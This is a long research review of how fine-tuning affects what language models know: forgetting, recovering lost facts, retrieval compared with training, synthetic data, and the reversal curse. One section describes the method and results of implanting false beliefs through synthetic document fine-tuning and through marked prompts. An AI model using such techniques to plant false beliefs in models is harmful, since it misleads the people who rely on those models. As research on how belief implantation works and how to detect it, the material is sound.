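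Training on a million places with name-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with about 4 points when the places were named with codes. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or codes made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38–41 points for places with name-like names and by 4 for those with codes.

The researchers also made places with names of intermediate similarity to those of real cities by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's vectors for these names resembled its vectors for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind.

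| Name of new place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Made from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the idea that the model loses old facts because its memory is full, since a million places with coded names take up room too. Kaplan and colleagues also see it as evidence against the idea that the model has learned to guess, since it had the same exposure to unknown facts in every condition. That argument is weaker, because a model could learn to guess whenever a name looks like a code, which wouldn't affect its answers about Milan, whereas a habit of guessing about "Bergadena" could easily spread to Milan.

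Their own explanation treats the model as an associative memory. Each subject x has a vector k(x), called its key, and each answer y has a vector u(y). The memory is a matrix W that adds up the stored pairs, and it scores an answer as follows:

W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

score of y for x = u(y)ᵀ W k(x)

Learning a new fact adds another pair to W. The effect on an old subject is

change in score = (learning rate) × (match between y and the new answer) × (k(new) · k(old))

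The last term is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose that for Milan, "Italy" scores 5 and "Greece" scores 3, and that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 4. With an overlap of 0.71, the score for Milan also rises, by 2.8, and "Greece" wins by 5.8 to 5. With an overlap of 0.45, it reaches only 4.8, and "Italy" still wins. (The scores are invented, and the example ignores any change to the score for "Italy".)

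When the new places are spread over many countries, these pushes partly cancel out. According to the theory, the typical size of what remains is proportional to

√(number of new facts × average squared overlap)

The model loses an old fact when this push exceeds the fact's margin, which is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the closest wrong one. Less firmly known facts have smaller margins, so they are easier to lose.

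The formula gets the order of the four conditions right, but its predictions are wrong when the measured similarities are used. Having a hundred times as many facts should multiply the effect by ten, so a million coded places should do more damage than 10,000 name-like ones. They did less than half as much. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative, and cosine similarity may be a poor measure of the overlap that matters.

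The model's vectors for real places also moved. Their average cosine distance from their original positions reached about 5% in the first pass, both with codes and with name-like places. It then stayed there with codes but rose to about 11% with name-like places. A shifted vector could make an old fact hard to retrieve even if the rest of the memory were intact, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the loss.

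### Losses that come before learning

Zucchet and colleagues found a different order of events when they took a small model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people and trained it on biographies of new ones. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when the model had learned hardly anything about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people.

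A likely reason is that, before fine-tuning, the model already made confident, wrong predictions about people it had never read about. Correcting these takes many updates, and the model's knowledge of old facts deteriorates in the meantime. In a control experiment, fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining caused no such collapse, and accuracy on them rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

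To see whether the model had lost access to its facts, Zucchet and colleagues measured its attention to names. The attention patterns barely changed. They then taught 8,192 pairs of random keys and values to a network with no attention and a single hidden layer of 256 units. Training it on new pairs produced the same sudden loss of old ones. They conclude that changes to the facts stored in feed-forward layers are the main cause of the loss.

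The small network shows that overwriting is enough to produce such a collapse, but not that it caused the one in the language model. The collapse also appears to have been incomplete. When the model's average loss on the original people had risen almost to that of a model with no knowledge of them, it could still get some of their attributes right. In some runs, the loss on the original people later fell without any further training on them. The model may have recovered facts it still stored, but the loss would also fall if the model became less confident in its wrong answers.

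Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data, a method called replay, helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

### Asking for the same fact in another way

If fine-tuning has overwritten a fact, changing the question shouldn't bring it back. Experiments by Dang and colleagues can test this because they separate the kind of fact from the task that uses it. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B additional pretraining on text about 2,000 of them and kept 1,000 of those for testing. The pretraining didn't include the remaining 1,000 people.

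Researchers first fine-tuned the model on direct questions about familiar people, then replaced them with unfamiliar people in the questions about one attribute at a time. Accuracy on that attribute fell from an average of 54% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three attributes, which still had training questions about familiar people, fell by about 1.5 percentage points. On a set of real-world questions, it fell from 19.9% to about 16%.

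The amount of new material mattered less than whether any familiar examples remained. Replacing a small share of the questions about an attribute with questions about unfamiliar people did limited harm if the other, familiar questions stayed in the data. When the researchers deleted the familiar questions, even a few about unfamiliar people did severe damage. Overwriting doesn't easily explain the difference, since the number of new facts was the same in both cases and the model trained for only three passes. The researchers used 20 passes when they wanted it to learn most of the unknown facts.

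In a second set of experiments, Dang and colleagues added 12 reasoning tasks, in which the model writes out an attribute and then uses it. For example, to find the tenth anniversary of someone's death, the model states the year of death and then adds ten. They replaced familiar people with strangers in one task at a time. The table compares accuracy with and without the replacement for one task from each attribute.

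| Task with strangers | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on direct questions about the same attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two people's birth years | 33.5% → 8.8% | 57.8% → 58.1% |
| Tenth anniversary of a death | 67.7% → 9.1% | 66.5% → 66.9% |
| Letters from the name of a major | 70.7% → 14.1% | 29.7% → 19.0% |
| Letters from the name of a university | 65.3% → 15.6% | 67.3% → 68.3% |

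The second row is especially hard to explain by overwriting. The model could rarely work out the tenth anniversary of a person's death, but it could still give the year of death as often as before. It could not have learned those years during fine-tuning, because the test people were not in the data. The same training run included direct questions about familiar people, which probably helped the model keep retrieving these facts, but the facts themselves must have survived. Majors are an exception, because the model also got worse at answering direct questions about them.

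The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In this comparison, training the model on one task using unfamiliar people lowered its performance on that task by 25.6% on average. Performance fell by 16.6% on questions that shared most of the task's words but asked for something else, and by only 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning but different wording. This pattern fits the idea that the model had learned to guess in response to particular wording.

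Dang and colleagues link this to the model attending less to names, and therefore more to the other words in the question. If those words prompt the model to guess, other questions containing them should be affected too.

This seems to contradict the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed, but the training texts may explain the difference. Zucchet and colleagues used full biographies that repeated the person's name in every sentence, whereas Dang and colleagues used questions in which words other than the name could predict the type of answer.

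The loss also appears to be reversible. Dang and colleagues trained a model on people it didn't know, then finished with a few questions about people it did know. Accuracy recovered considerably, even for an attribute that the final questions didn't cover. Those questions contained no facts about the test people, so they must have restored the model's ability to retrieve facts it still held.

### What worked examples bring back

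Worked examples in a prompt can help a model produce facts it still holds but fails to recall, though not facts that fine-tuning has erased. However, the examples may also help the model guess.

Gong and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on known facts with models fine-tuned on unknown ones. Worked examples closed most of the gap between them, even after training had run to completion, when the damage was greatest. The table shows how many points higher the model trained on known facts scored.

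| Test | Model | Question only | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| EntityQuestions | Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 11.1 | 0.1 |

On these tests, then, most of the gap probably arose because the model could no longer access facts it still held. The remaining few points on EntityQuestions may reflect facts that were overwritten, or facts that a better prompt could have recovered. But the scores are totals, so they don't show whether the model regained the same answers it had lost in training.

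When the models wrote short biographies instead of answering questions, the gap was only about 3 points, and worked examples hardly reduced it. Rewording the questions in EntityQuestions lowered the scores and left a large gap. This appears to conflict with the small losses on reworded questions that Dang and colleagues found, but their model had also been trained on many other tasks involving familiar people, which may have preserved other ways of retrieving the facts.

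Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model on questions in which they had made familiar names unrecognisable by inserting the characters "$&". The model then answered 44.7% of similar test questions correctly, compared with 83.1% for a model trained and tested on normal names. When they prompted both models to remove any special characters and think step by step, the model trained on garbled names scored 84.1% and the other scored 86.7%, so the facts were still in the model. This test mostly measures whether a model recognises names, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a model learns new facts.

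The most direct test would be to ask Kaplan and colleagues' model again for each fact it lost, with worked examples in the prompt. Facts it then gave correctly would have been still stored but inaccessible, and most of the others would probably have been overwritten.

### Undoing the largest changes

Another way to recover lost answers is to reverse part of the fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* tried this after finding that more training data could make models worse. The researchers sorted questions about places into five groups by how often the original model completed the fact correctly, then trained for one pass on 240 or 1,920 examples from a single group.

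Llama-3-8B scored about 9 points lower after training on 1,920 facts it never got right than after training on 240 such facts. The gap between training on 1,920 examples and training on 240 could reach 14 points, but only when the model never got the 1,920 facts right and sometimes got the 240 right, so that gap reflects the choice of facts as well as their number.

The researchers then ranked the weights by how much fine-tuning had changed them and restored the most changed ones to their original values. Fewer than 1% of the weights accounted for more than 70% of the total change. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on questions about the same kinds of facts as in training.

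| Weights restored | 240 facts, never right before | 1,920 facts, never right before | 1,920 facts, right in 25–50% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 61.7% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 54.8% | 62.2% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Restoring a fifth of the weights reversed over 90% of the total change and still improved the scores in all three columns. Accuracy on the training facts also improved, so many of the changes weren't helping the model fit its training data. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning must have come from the smaller changes.

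Restoring weights is risky because the safe amount varies. With 1,920 facts that the model had usually got right before, restoring 20% of the weights raised accuracy from 57.7% to 58.9%, but restoring 40% cut it to 6.9%. A developer would need separate test questions to choose the amount. The recovery also doesn't show whether the lost facts had been erased or had only become inaccessible, since the original weights would bring them back either way.

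*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models gave to likely answers. The larger the difference, the more errors the fine-tuned model made on well-known facts.

### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

If drifting probabilities go together with lost facts, limiting the drift might preserve them. Self-distillation does this by training the model to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues used the following procedure:

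1. Train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the answer format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and keep its weights fixed.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next token differ from the teacher's.

The total loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

Here L_task is the usual loss for predicting the training answer, L_distill measures the difference from the teacher, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to the training examples, which don't include the old facts the model is meant to keep.

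The table compares this with methods that restrict the weights instead, each with its best settings.

| Method | Accuracy on left-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty for moving weights away from an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With self-distillation, the model kept far more of the old facts, and its score on new facts was about one point lower. The method also worked in two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, which scored about 95% on the left-out facts, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

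The penalty needs to cover only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty therefore seems to work by preserving the balance between plausible answers, such as "Italy" and "Greece". Limiting the size of weight changes doesn't preserve this balance. A stronger penalty protects old facts better but makes the model learn new ones more slowly. The method also requires a set of known facts, and the teacher has to process every training example alongside the model.

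Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses that contain facts only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only the attention weights. The test had just 229 questions, so the difference between the last two results means little. A judging model preferred the self-distilled model's responses to reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 47.2% for attention-only training.

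When a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, training fewer weights is simpler, but which weights to train may depend on the model. Kaplan and colleagues report that for the two larger models, training all the attention weights still did damage, and only training a single type of attention matrix gave the same protection.

Another low-effort option is to finish training on familiar examples, as Dang and colleagues did. When these made up 20% of the data, the model performed almost as well as one trained only on familiar facts. Even 5% placed at the end worked better than mixing the same examples in at random. A developer who wanted to keep the new facts would also have to check that the model could still recall them after this last stage.

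The remaining option is to leave unknown facts out of the training data. *Stick to What You Know* does this by restricting training answers to claims the base model already knows. Kaplan and colleagues' model ended about 18 points higher on other well-known facts when its training data contained only known ones. But filtering too strictly can hurt accuracy on less familiar facts. Their filtered data contained only facts the model knew very well, and its accuracy on facts it barely knew dropped from about 16% to 4–5%. When the data included unknown facts, that accuracy stayed at about 14%.

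## What it takes to teach new facts by fine-tuning

Kaplan and colleagues' model learned over 90% of the new facts in its fine-tuning data, but that score covers facts it had practised as questions. Developers usually want a model to learn from documents, such as news reports or a company's manuals, and answer whatever people ask about them. The first careful attempts at this went badly, and later experiments traced much of the failure to the form and amount of the training text.

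### News articles compared with retrieval

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared two ways of giving a model new information. The first was to continue next-token training on documents that contain it. The second was retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

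The test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages. One version of the fine-tuning data also included ten paraphrases of each passage.

| Model (7 billion weights) | No training | Trained on the articles | Trained with ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
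|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca-2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the articles alone taught the models very little, and it lowered Llama-2's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The untrained models beat 25% partly because they could rule out some options from general knowledge. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases in all three models. Even with ten paraphrases, Mistral and Orca-2 gained only about a quarter as much as they did from retrieval.

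Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model learns a new fact only if the training data repeats it in many different wordings. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results on pretraining, but the evidence is weaker because each paraphrase also increased the amount of training text. Their comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval also suits retrieval unusually well, since every question came from a single passage that a search could find.

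The result was similar for newer events and harder questions. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote over 10,000 questions that each combine several pieces of information about events in 2024. Training three models on articles about these events raised their accuracy by only 4–7 points, to 32–39%, while retrieval raised it to 65–75%. Training on questions raised it the most, to 81–88%.

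Much of the gain in that last figure may come from practice with similar questions rather than from learning new facts. The training questions covered the same events as the test questions, and the models learned to choose among options through an output layer added for this purpose. The same kind of training also raised the models' scores from about 35–45% to about 80–87% on school science questions, whose facts were probably in their pretraining data.

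### Teaching Gemini a tone and teaching it the news

Model providers often say in their documentation that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, first reproduced this contrast in Gemini 1.5 Pro, using LoRA and 40 passes through the data for both style and facts.

For style, they rewrote a chatbot's replies in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained separate models on 500–700 conversations in each tone. Another model then had to match ten new replies to the ten tones. It matched 96.3% of them correctly.

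In one study, researchers trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport events from 2024, which took place after Gemini's training data ended. When tested on exam questions, such as what heat index Iba in the Philippines recorded on April 28, 2024 (53 °C), the models got 11% right.

The two experiments differ in much more than style and facts. The tone models trained and took their test in the same conversational format, while the news models trained on articles and then faced questions. A tone is also a single thing to learn, and the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these differences separately:

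| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Kind of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Whom or what the facts concern | Real entities, invented entities, or a persona the model should adopt |
| Training format | Questions and answers, longer conversations, Wikipedia-style articles, reasoning problems, or role-play |
| Test | Direct questions, conversational questions, role-play, filling a gap in an article, completing an article, or reasoning |

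The researchers made up most of the details. A botanical entry might say that a shrub grows in 142 valleys, and a paired version of a fact would give a different number or name. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. The researchers kept only test items that the original model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt included the information. They trained nearly 700 models and gave each one all six tests, which appears to be what they mean by some 4,000 experiments.

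### Which facts and formats worked

Accuracy was usually highest when the training format resembled the test. That alone would explain part of the 11%, but some formats also worked better than others. Training on questions and answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. It even beat training on Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill gaps in such articles. Articles were among the worst training formats for every test, especially direct questions.

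Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble recalling a fact it has read in the middle of a long text. The biography experiments suggest that this may be because the model relies on cues in the surrounding text that a question lacks. One of the training articles, for example, gives the shrub's height, lifespan, soil acidity and about a dozen other figures in two paragraphs, and these can all act as cues for "142".

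Numbers were consistently harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models nearly always gave a number of roughly the right size, but their wrong answers were not close. One model said that 912 people had donated to a legal campaign when the answer was 578. It had apparently learned only what kind of number to expect. Emotional facts, such as a baker's satisfaction when her dough rises, were at least as easy to learn as categories.

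Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, roughly following a power law, although the training data and the number of passes grew too. Accuracy did not clearly depend on whether the facts concerned a real entity, an invented one or the model's own persona. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the same patterns.

### Do tasks and facts differ in kind?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that task training and fact teaching do not differ in kind. In their view, fact teaching usually fails because it tends to involve more information, more numbers and worse formats. They also describe a series of small steps from one to the other. A model can learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to act as an England player at a World Cup, and finally to act as if England had won it. The last step amounts to learning a false fact, but no single step seems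 to mark a change from style to knowledge.

The chain proves little, since small steps can connect very different things. The experiments are more convincing. If facts about the outside world needed a special kind of learning, facts about a persona should have been easier to learn, and they were not, though the persona facts always came as role-play, so that comparison covers only one format. The gradual decline from 20 facts to 4,000 also suggests a difference of degree.

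It isn't surprising that a tone is easier to learn than 4,000 three-digit numbers, since it contains far less information. Picking one of ten tones takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Picking one of the 900 three-digit numbers takes about 9.8 bits, so picking 4,000 such numbers takes about 39,000 bits.

However, the experiments don't test the most important distinction here, between extracting what a model already holds and teaching it something new. Gemini could already write sarcastically before fine-tuning, so training on sarcastic replies selected a way of writing it had learned in pretraining, which is closer to extraction than to teaching. The 142 valleys were new to the model. The grid contains only new facts, since even the "emotional" ones are invented statements that the model has to repeat. The results therefore support the claim that a fact's topic doesn't determine whether fine-tuning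 can teach it, but they don't show that extracting a stored fact and storing a new one are the same process. Adding facts that the model already holds but fails to state, in the same formats and quantities, would test that.

### When the prompt already contains the answer

In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment that kept the facts the same and varied only the training task. They collected 126 facts about seven events of 2024, including the Olympic Games and the Nobel Prizes. They turned every fact into four training tasks and fine-tuned separate copies of five models on each task. The test questions covered the same facts but shared little wording with the training questions except names. Before training, most models could answer only 5–10% of the test questions.

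| Training task | Questions answered correctly afterwards |
|---|---|
| Answering a question about the fact | 48% |
| Filling in a missing word | 32% |
| Converting the fact to JSON, a structured data format | 20% |
| Translating the fact from French to English | 17% |

(The scores listed for individual models after question answering average 53%, not 48%, but the order of the tasks is the same.)

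Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to "cognitive engagement". They argue that answering questions and filling in blanks require a model to understand the content, while translation and conversion only map one string to another. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. Suppose the fact is that India won the men's T20 World Cup in 2024. In the translation task, the prompt includes this fact in French, so the model can produce "India" by reading the prompt, and storing the fact would help little. In the question task, the prompt leaves out India, so the model can improve only by linking the World Cup to India in its weights. Fill-in-the-blank prompts also leave out the answer, which is consistent with that task ranking second.

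The test consisted of questions, which favours the model trained on questions. But format can't explain everything, because fill-in-the-blank exercises look no more like questions than translation does, and four of the five models did clearly better after them than after translation. The difference was smaller for Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 21% after fill-in-the-blank training and 14% after translation.

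Larger models learned more from the same data. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 1.5 billion weights reached 38% accuracy after training on questions, while the one with 72 billion reached 72%. All the models did worse on questions that required them to apply a fact in a broader context.

### Turning a small library into a large one

Writing questions works when a developer knows in advance what people will ask. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach a model the content of a small collection without aiming at any particular questions. Their idea was to use a language model to expand the collection into a much larger and more varied one, and then to train on the result as if it were ordinary pretraining text. Their algorithm, EntiGraph, works in three steps:

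1. **List the entities.** A language model reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts that matter in it. For a textbook on linear algebra, the list might include "vector" and "linear space".
2. **Relate them.** For each pair and each triple of entities, the language model gets the document again and writes a new text on how those entities are related in it.
3. **Train.** The model that is to learn the material trains on all these texts by predicting the next token.

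The second step produces varied text. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each combination makes the generating model approach the same content from a different direction. The model is less likely to invent things because its prompt always includes the source document.

Yang, Band and colleagues applied this to 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism. They used GPT-4 to expand the 1.3 million tokens in these texts into 455 million, about 350 times as many. They then trained Llama-3-8B for two passes over the new texts, mixed with some general web text, and tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without giving it the documents.

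Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, with each doubling of the synthetic text adding about the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse, as had happened when Llama-2 was trained on the news articles. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents helped, but so much more slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still rising at ten paraphrases, the most they tested.

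Retrieval raised the untrained model to 60.4%, so training on the synthetic texts achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval. Paraphrases achieved only a quarter on the news questions, partly because retrieval added about 40 points there, compared with 21 here. GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions correctly with the right document in the prompt, so much higher scores were possible than the small model reached with retrieval. Combining training and retrieval gave 62.6%, whereas for the news articles the combination had been slightly worse than retrieval alone.

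### Why rewriting helps when it adds no information

EntiGraph's texts are meant to contain nothing that the source documents don't already say or imply. To explain why they help, Yang, Band and colleagues propose a simple model in which knowledge consists of links between entities. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a language model trained on the source memorises those two links but not the link from A to C. The language model that writes the synthetic texts is asked how A relates to C, follows the path through B, and states the link. A model trained on the synthetic texts can then memorise that link directly.

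If t is the number of synthetic texts, the share of pairs the model knows is roughly

known(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C determines how much can be added by following paths. The sum is over groups of pairs, where μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k and a(k) is the chance that one new text supplies a given pair in that group. Pairs that turn up in many texts fill in sooner than pairs that turn up rarely, and adding the groups together gives a curve that rises linearly at first, then log-linearly, and finally levels off. The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, though a formula this flexible would fit many smooth curves.

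The explanation implies that the model can learn only what follows from the source, however much text the algorithm produces. It also implies that GPT-4 does much of the reasoning, by drawing conclusions that the smaller model then memorises. Some of GPT-4's own knowledge could have entered the texts too, since without the documents it answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, compared with Llama's 39.5%.

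### False facts as a test of teaching

It is hard to rule out that a model already had some trace of a true fact, even a recent one, before fine-tuning. False facts mostly avoid this problem. If the pretraining data never included the claim that cakes are baked at 450 °F, and the model starts to produce it after fine-tuning, the model must have learned it from fine-tuning. Teaching a false fact is also harder than ordinary teaching, because the new claim has to override what the model has stored (350 °F).

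In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare ways of putting facts into a model. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting details. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news reports and textbook chapters, wrote documents of each type, and revised them. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 of these documents, or about 20 million tokens, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In most experiments, they taught it one false fact at a time.

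Slocum and colleagues wanted to know if the model would treat the fact as it treats facts from pretraining, which they call the depth of a belief. They measured three things:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact where nobody mentions it? After training on the cake fact, it might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
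- **Robustness.** Does it keep to the fact when a prompt warns that its training contained something false, when it has to find the error in a text, or when another model argues against it over four turns?
- **Internal representation.** Do probes trained to separate true statements from false ones classify the fact as true?

They taught 24 false facts of four kinds. The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact had been beforehand.

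| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold; a stricter probe could not tell it from a true fact |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold; the stricter probe missed three facts out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but the stricter probe detected it |
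| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the stricter probe detected it |

The first row is the weakest evidence that fine-tuning taught the model new facts. The true events were mostly surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the model already assigned high probability to the false versions before training. The second and third rows are stronger evidence, because fine-tuning had to override something that pretraining supported.

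The ordinary probes accepted nearly all the implanted facts as true and rejected the facts they replaced. The stricter probe came from a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and looked for any single direction in the activations that separated the false facts from both the implanted and the natural true ones. Finding one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false facts, because the probe may have picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in web text.

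The model's beliefs about gravity were inconsistent. It would use the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then correctly identify it as the mistake in a text it was asked to criticise. Pressure made little difference to its belief in more plausible facts. The researchers also implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, one at a time, and on average the model kept to them about equally well however long it reasoned before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still answered with the implanted figure of 450 °F.

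### What makes a false fact take hold

The probability that the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, measured before fine-tuning, was a good predictor of success. It explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Asking the model to rate a fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

The model usually began to accept a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1–5 million tokens, though egregious facts needed more. For plausible facts, several passes over a smaller set of documents worked about as well as one pass over a large set. But for an egregious fact, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the model's acceptance from 80% to 50%.

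Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing only how many different prompts had produced them. When every document was a paraphrase of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions as with the most varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. So paraphrases may be enough to teach a model to state a fact, but applying it in other tasks seems to require documents that use it in different ways.

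The apparent authority of the documents hardly mattered. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. Stating the fact clearly and keeping the documents consistent with each other helped far more than making them realistic.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that articles are a poor way to teach facts. But Zhao and colleagues allowed only 10,000 characters per fact, or about 2,500 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues used about 8,000 times as much for each false fact and its supporting story. With that much text, the format seems to matter less, since training on invented conversations worked as well as training on documents, provided the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the replies. The tests also differed. Zhao and colleagues often required an exact number, while Slocum and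 colleagues had a model judge which of two worlds an answer fitted better, and left out unclear answers.

### Direct editing and false facts in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a recent method that calculates a change to the weights directly, as Meng and colleagues did with GPT-2. It did badly on nearly every measure. It often implanted one aspect of a false fact but not a consistent set of beliefs around it, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help.

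Meng and colleagues measured their far higher success rate only on the edited statements. The comparison also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it needs a short subject and a short new answer, while the false facts came with whole stories that the researchers had to cut into single sentences. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. If the missing context is added, the subject's vector also encodes the rest of the sentence, and the edit attaches the new answer to the wrong thing.

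Stating the false fact in the prompt worked better than editing. The model used the fact in its tasks almost as well as a model trained on documents, but it usually abandoned the fact when challenged. Telling a model without that training to pretend the fact was true had the same weakness, which is good evidence that the trained model was not merely pretending.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove that weakness with training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a prompt that gave the document's fact between special markers. Then they put a new false fact between the markers and counted how often the model acted on it without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

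Training never put the new fact into the model's weights. The model had instead learned to treat marked statements as its own knowledge. It still came close to models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact when tested on the fact's consequences and on rough estimates, except on events after its training data ended. A model can therefore pass these tests of generality without having stored the fact. Even a reading of its activations showed few signs that it represented the marked fact as false. The clearest difference was that the models trained on documents were more likely to keep asserting the fact after a user challenged it twice. Resistance to challenge is therefore a better sign that a model has been taught a fact than use of the fact in related tasks.

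Training on so many documents about one fact also has side effects. When the training data left out the ordinary web pages, Slocum and colleagues' models sometimes brought up the implanted fact in conversations that had little to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", but their own model kept most of that ability.

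## Why a taught fact may fail in reversed questions and reasoning

Slocum and colleagues found that a model can learn to state a fact without being able to use it well in other tasks. It can even learn a fact almost perfectly in one form and still fail questions whose answers follow directly from it, the simplest of which just reverse the fact.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to answer questions that give B and ask for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. The data had three parts, each with 30 facts in 30 wordings:

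- **Name first**, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- **Description first**, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
- **Both orders**, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round.

Every paraphrase of a fact kept the fact's original order. The test used new questions about the people in the first two parts. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer.

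| Order in training | Question gives the name | Question gives the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

(The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name.)

Scoring only exact matches could hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than the probability of a random name from the training data. Using a dataset more than ten times as large, other training settings, or a Llama model didn't help. But when the original sentence was in the prompt, models could easily answer the reversed question.

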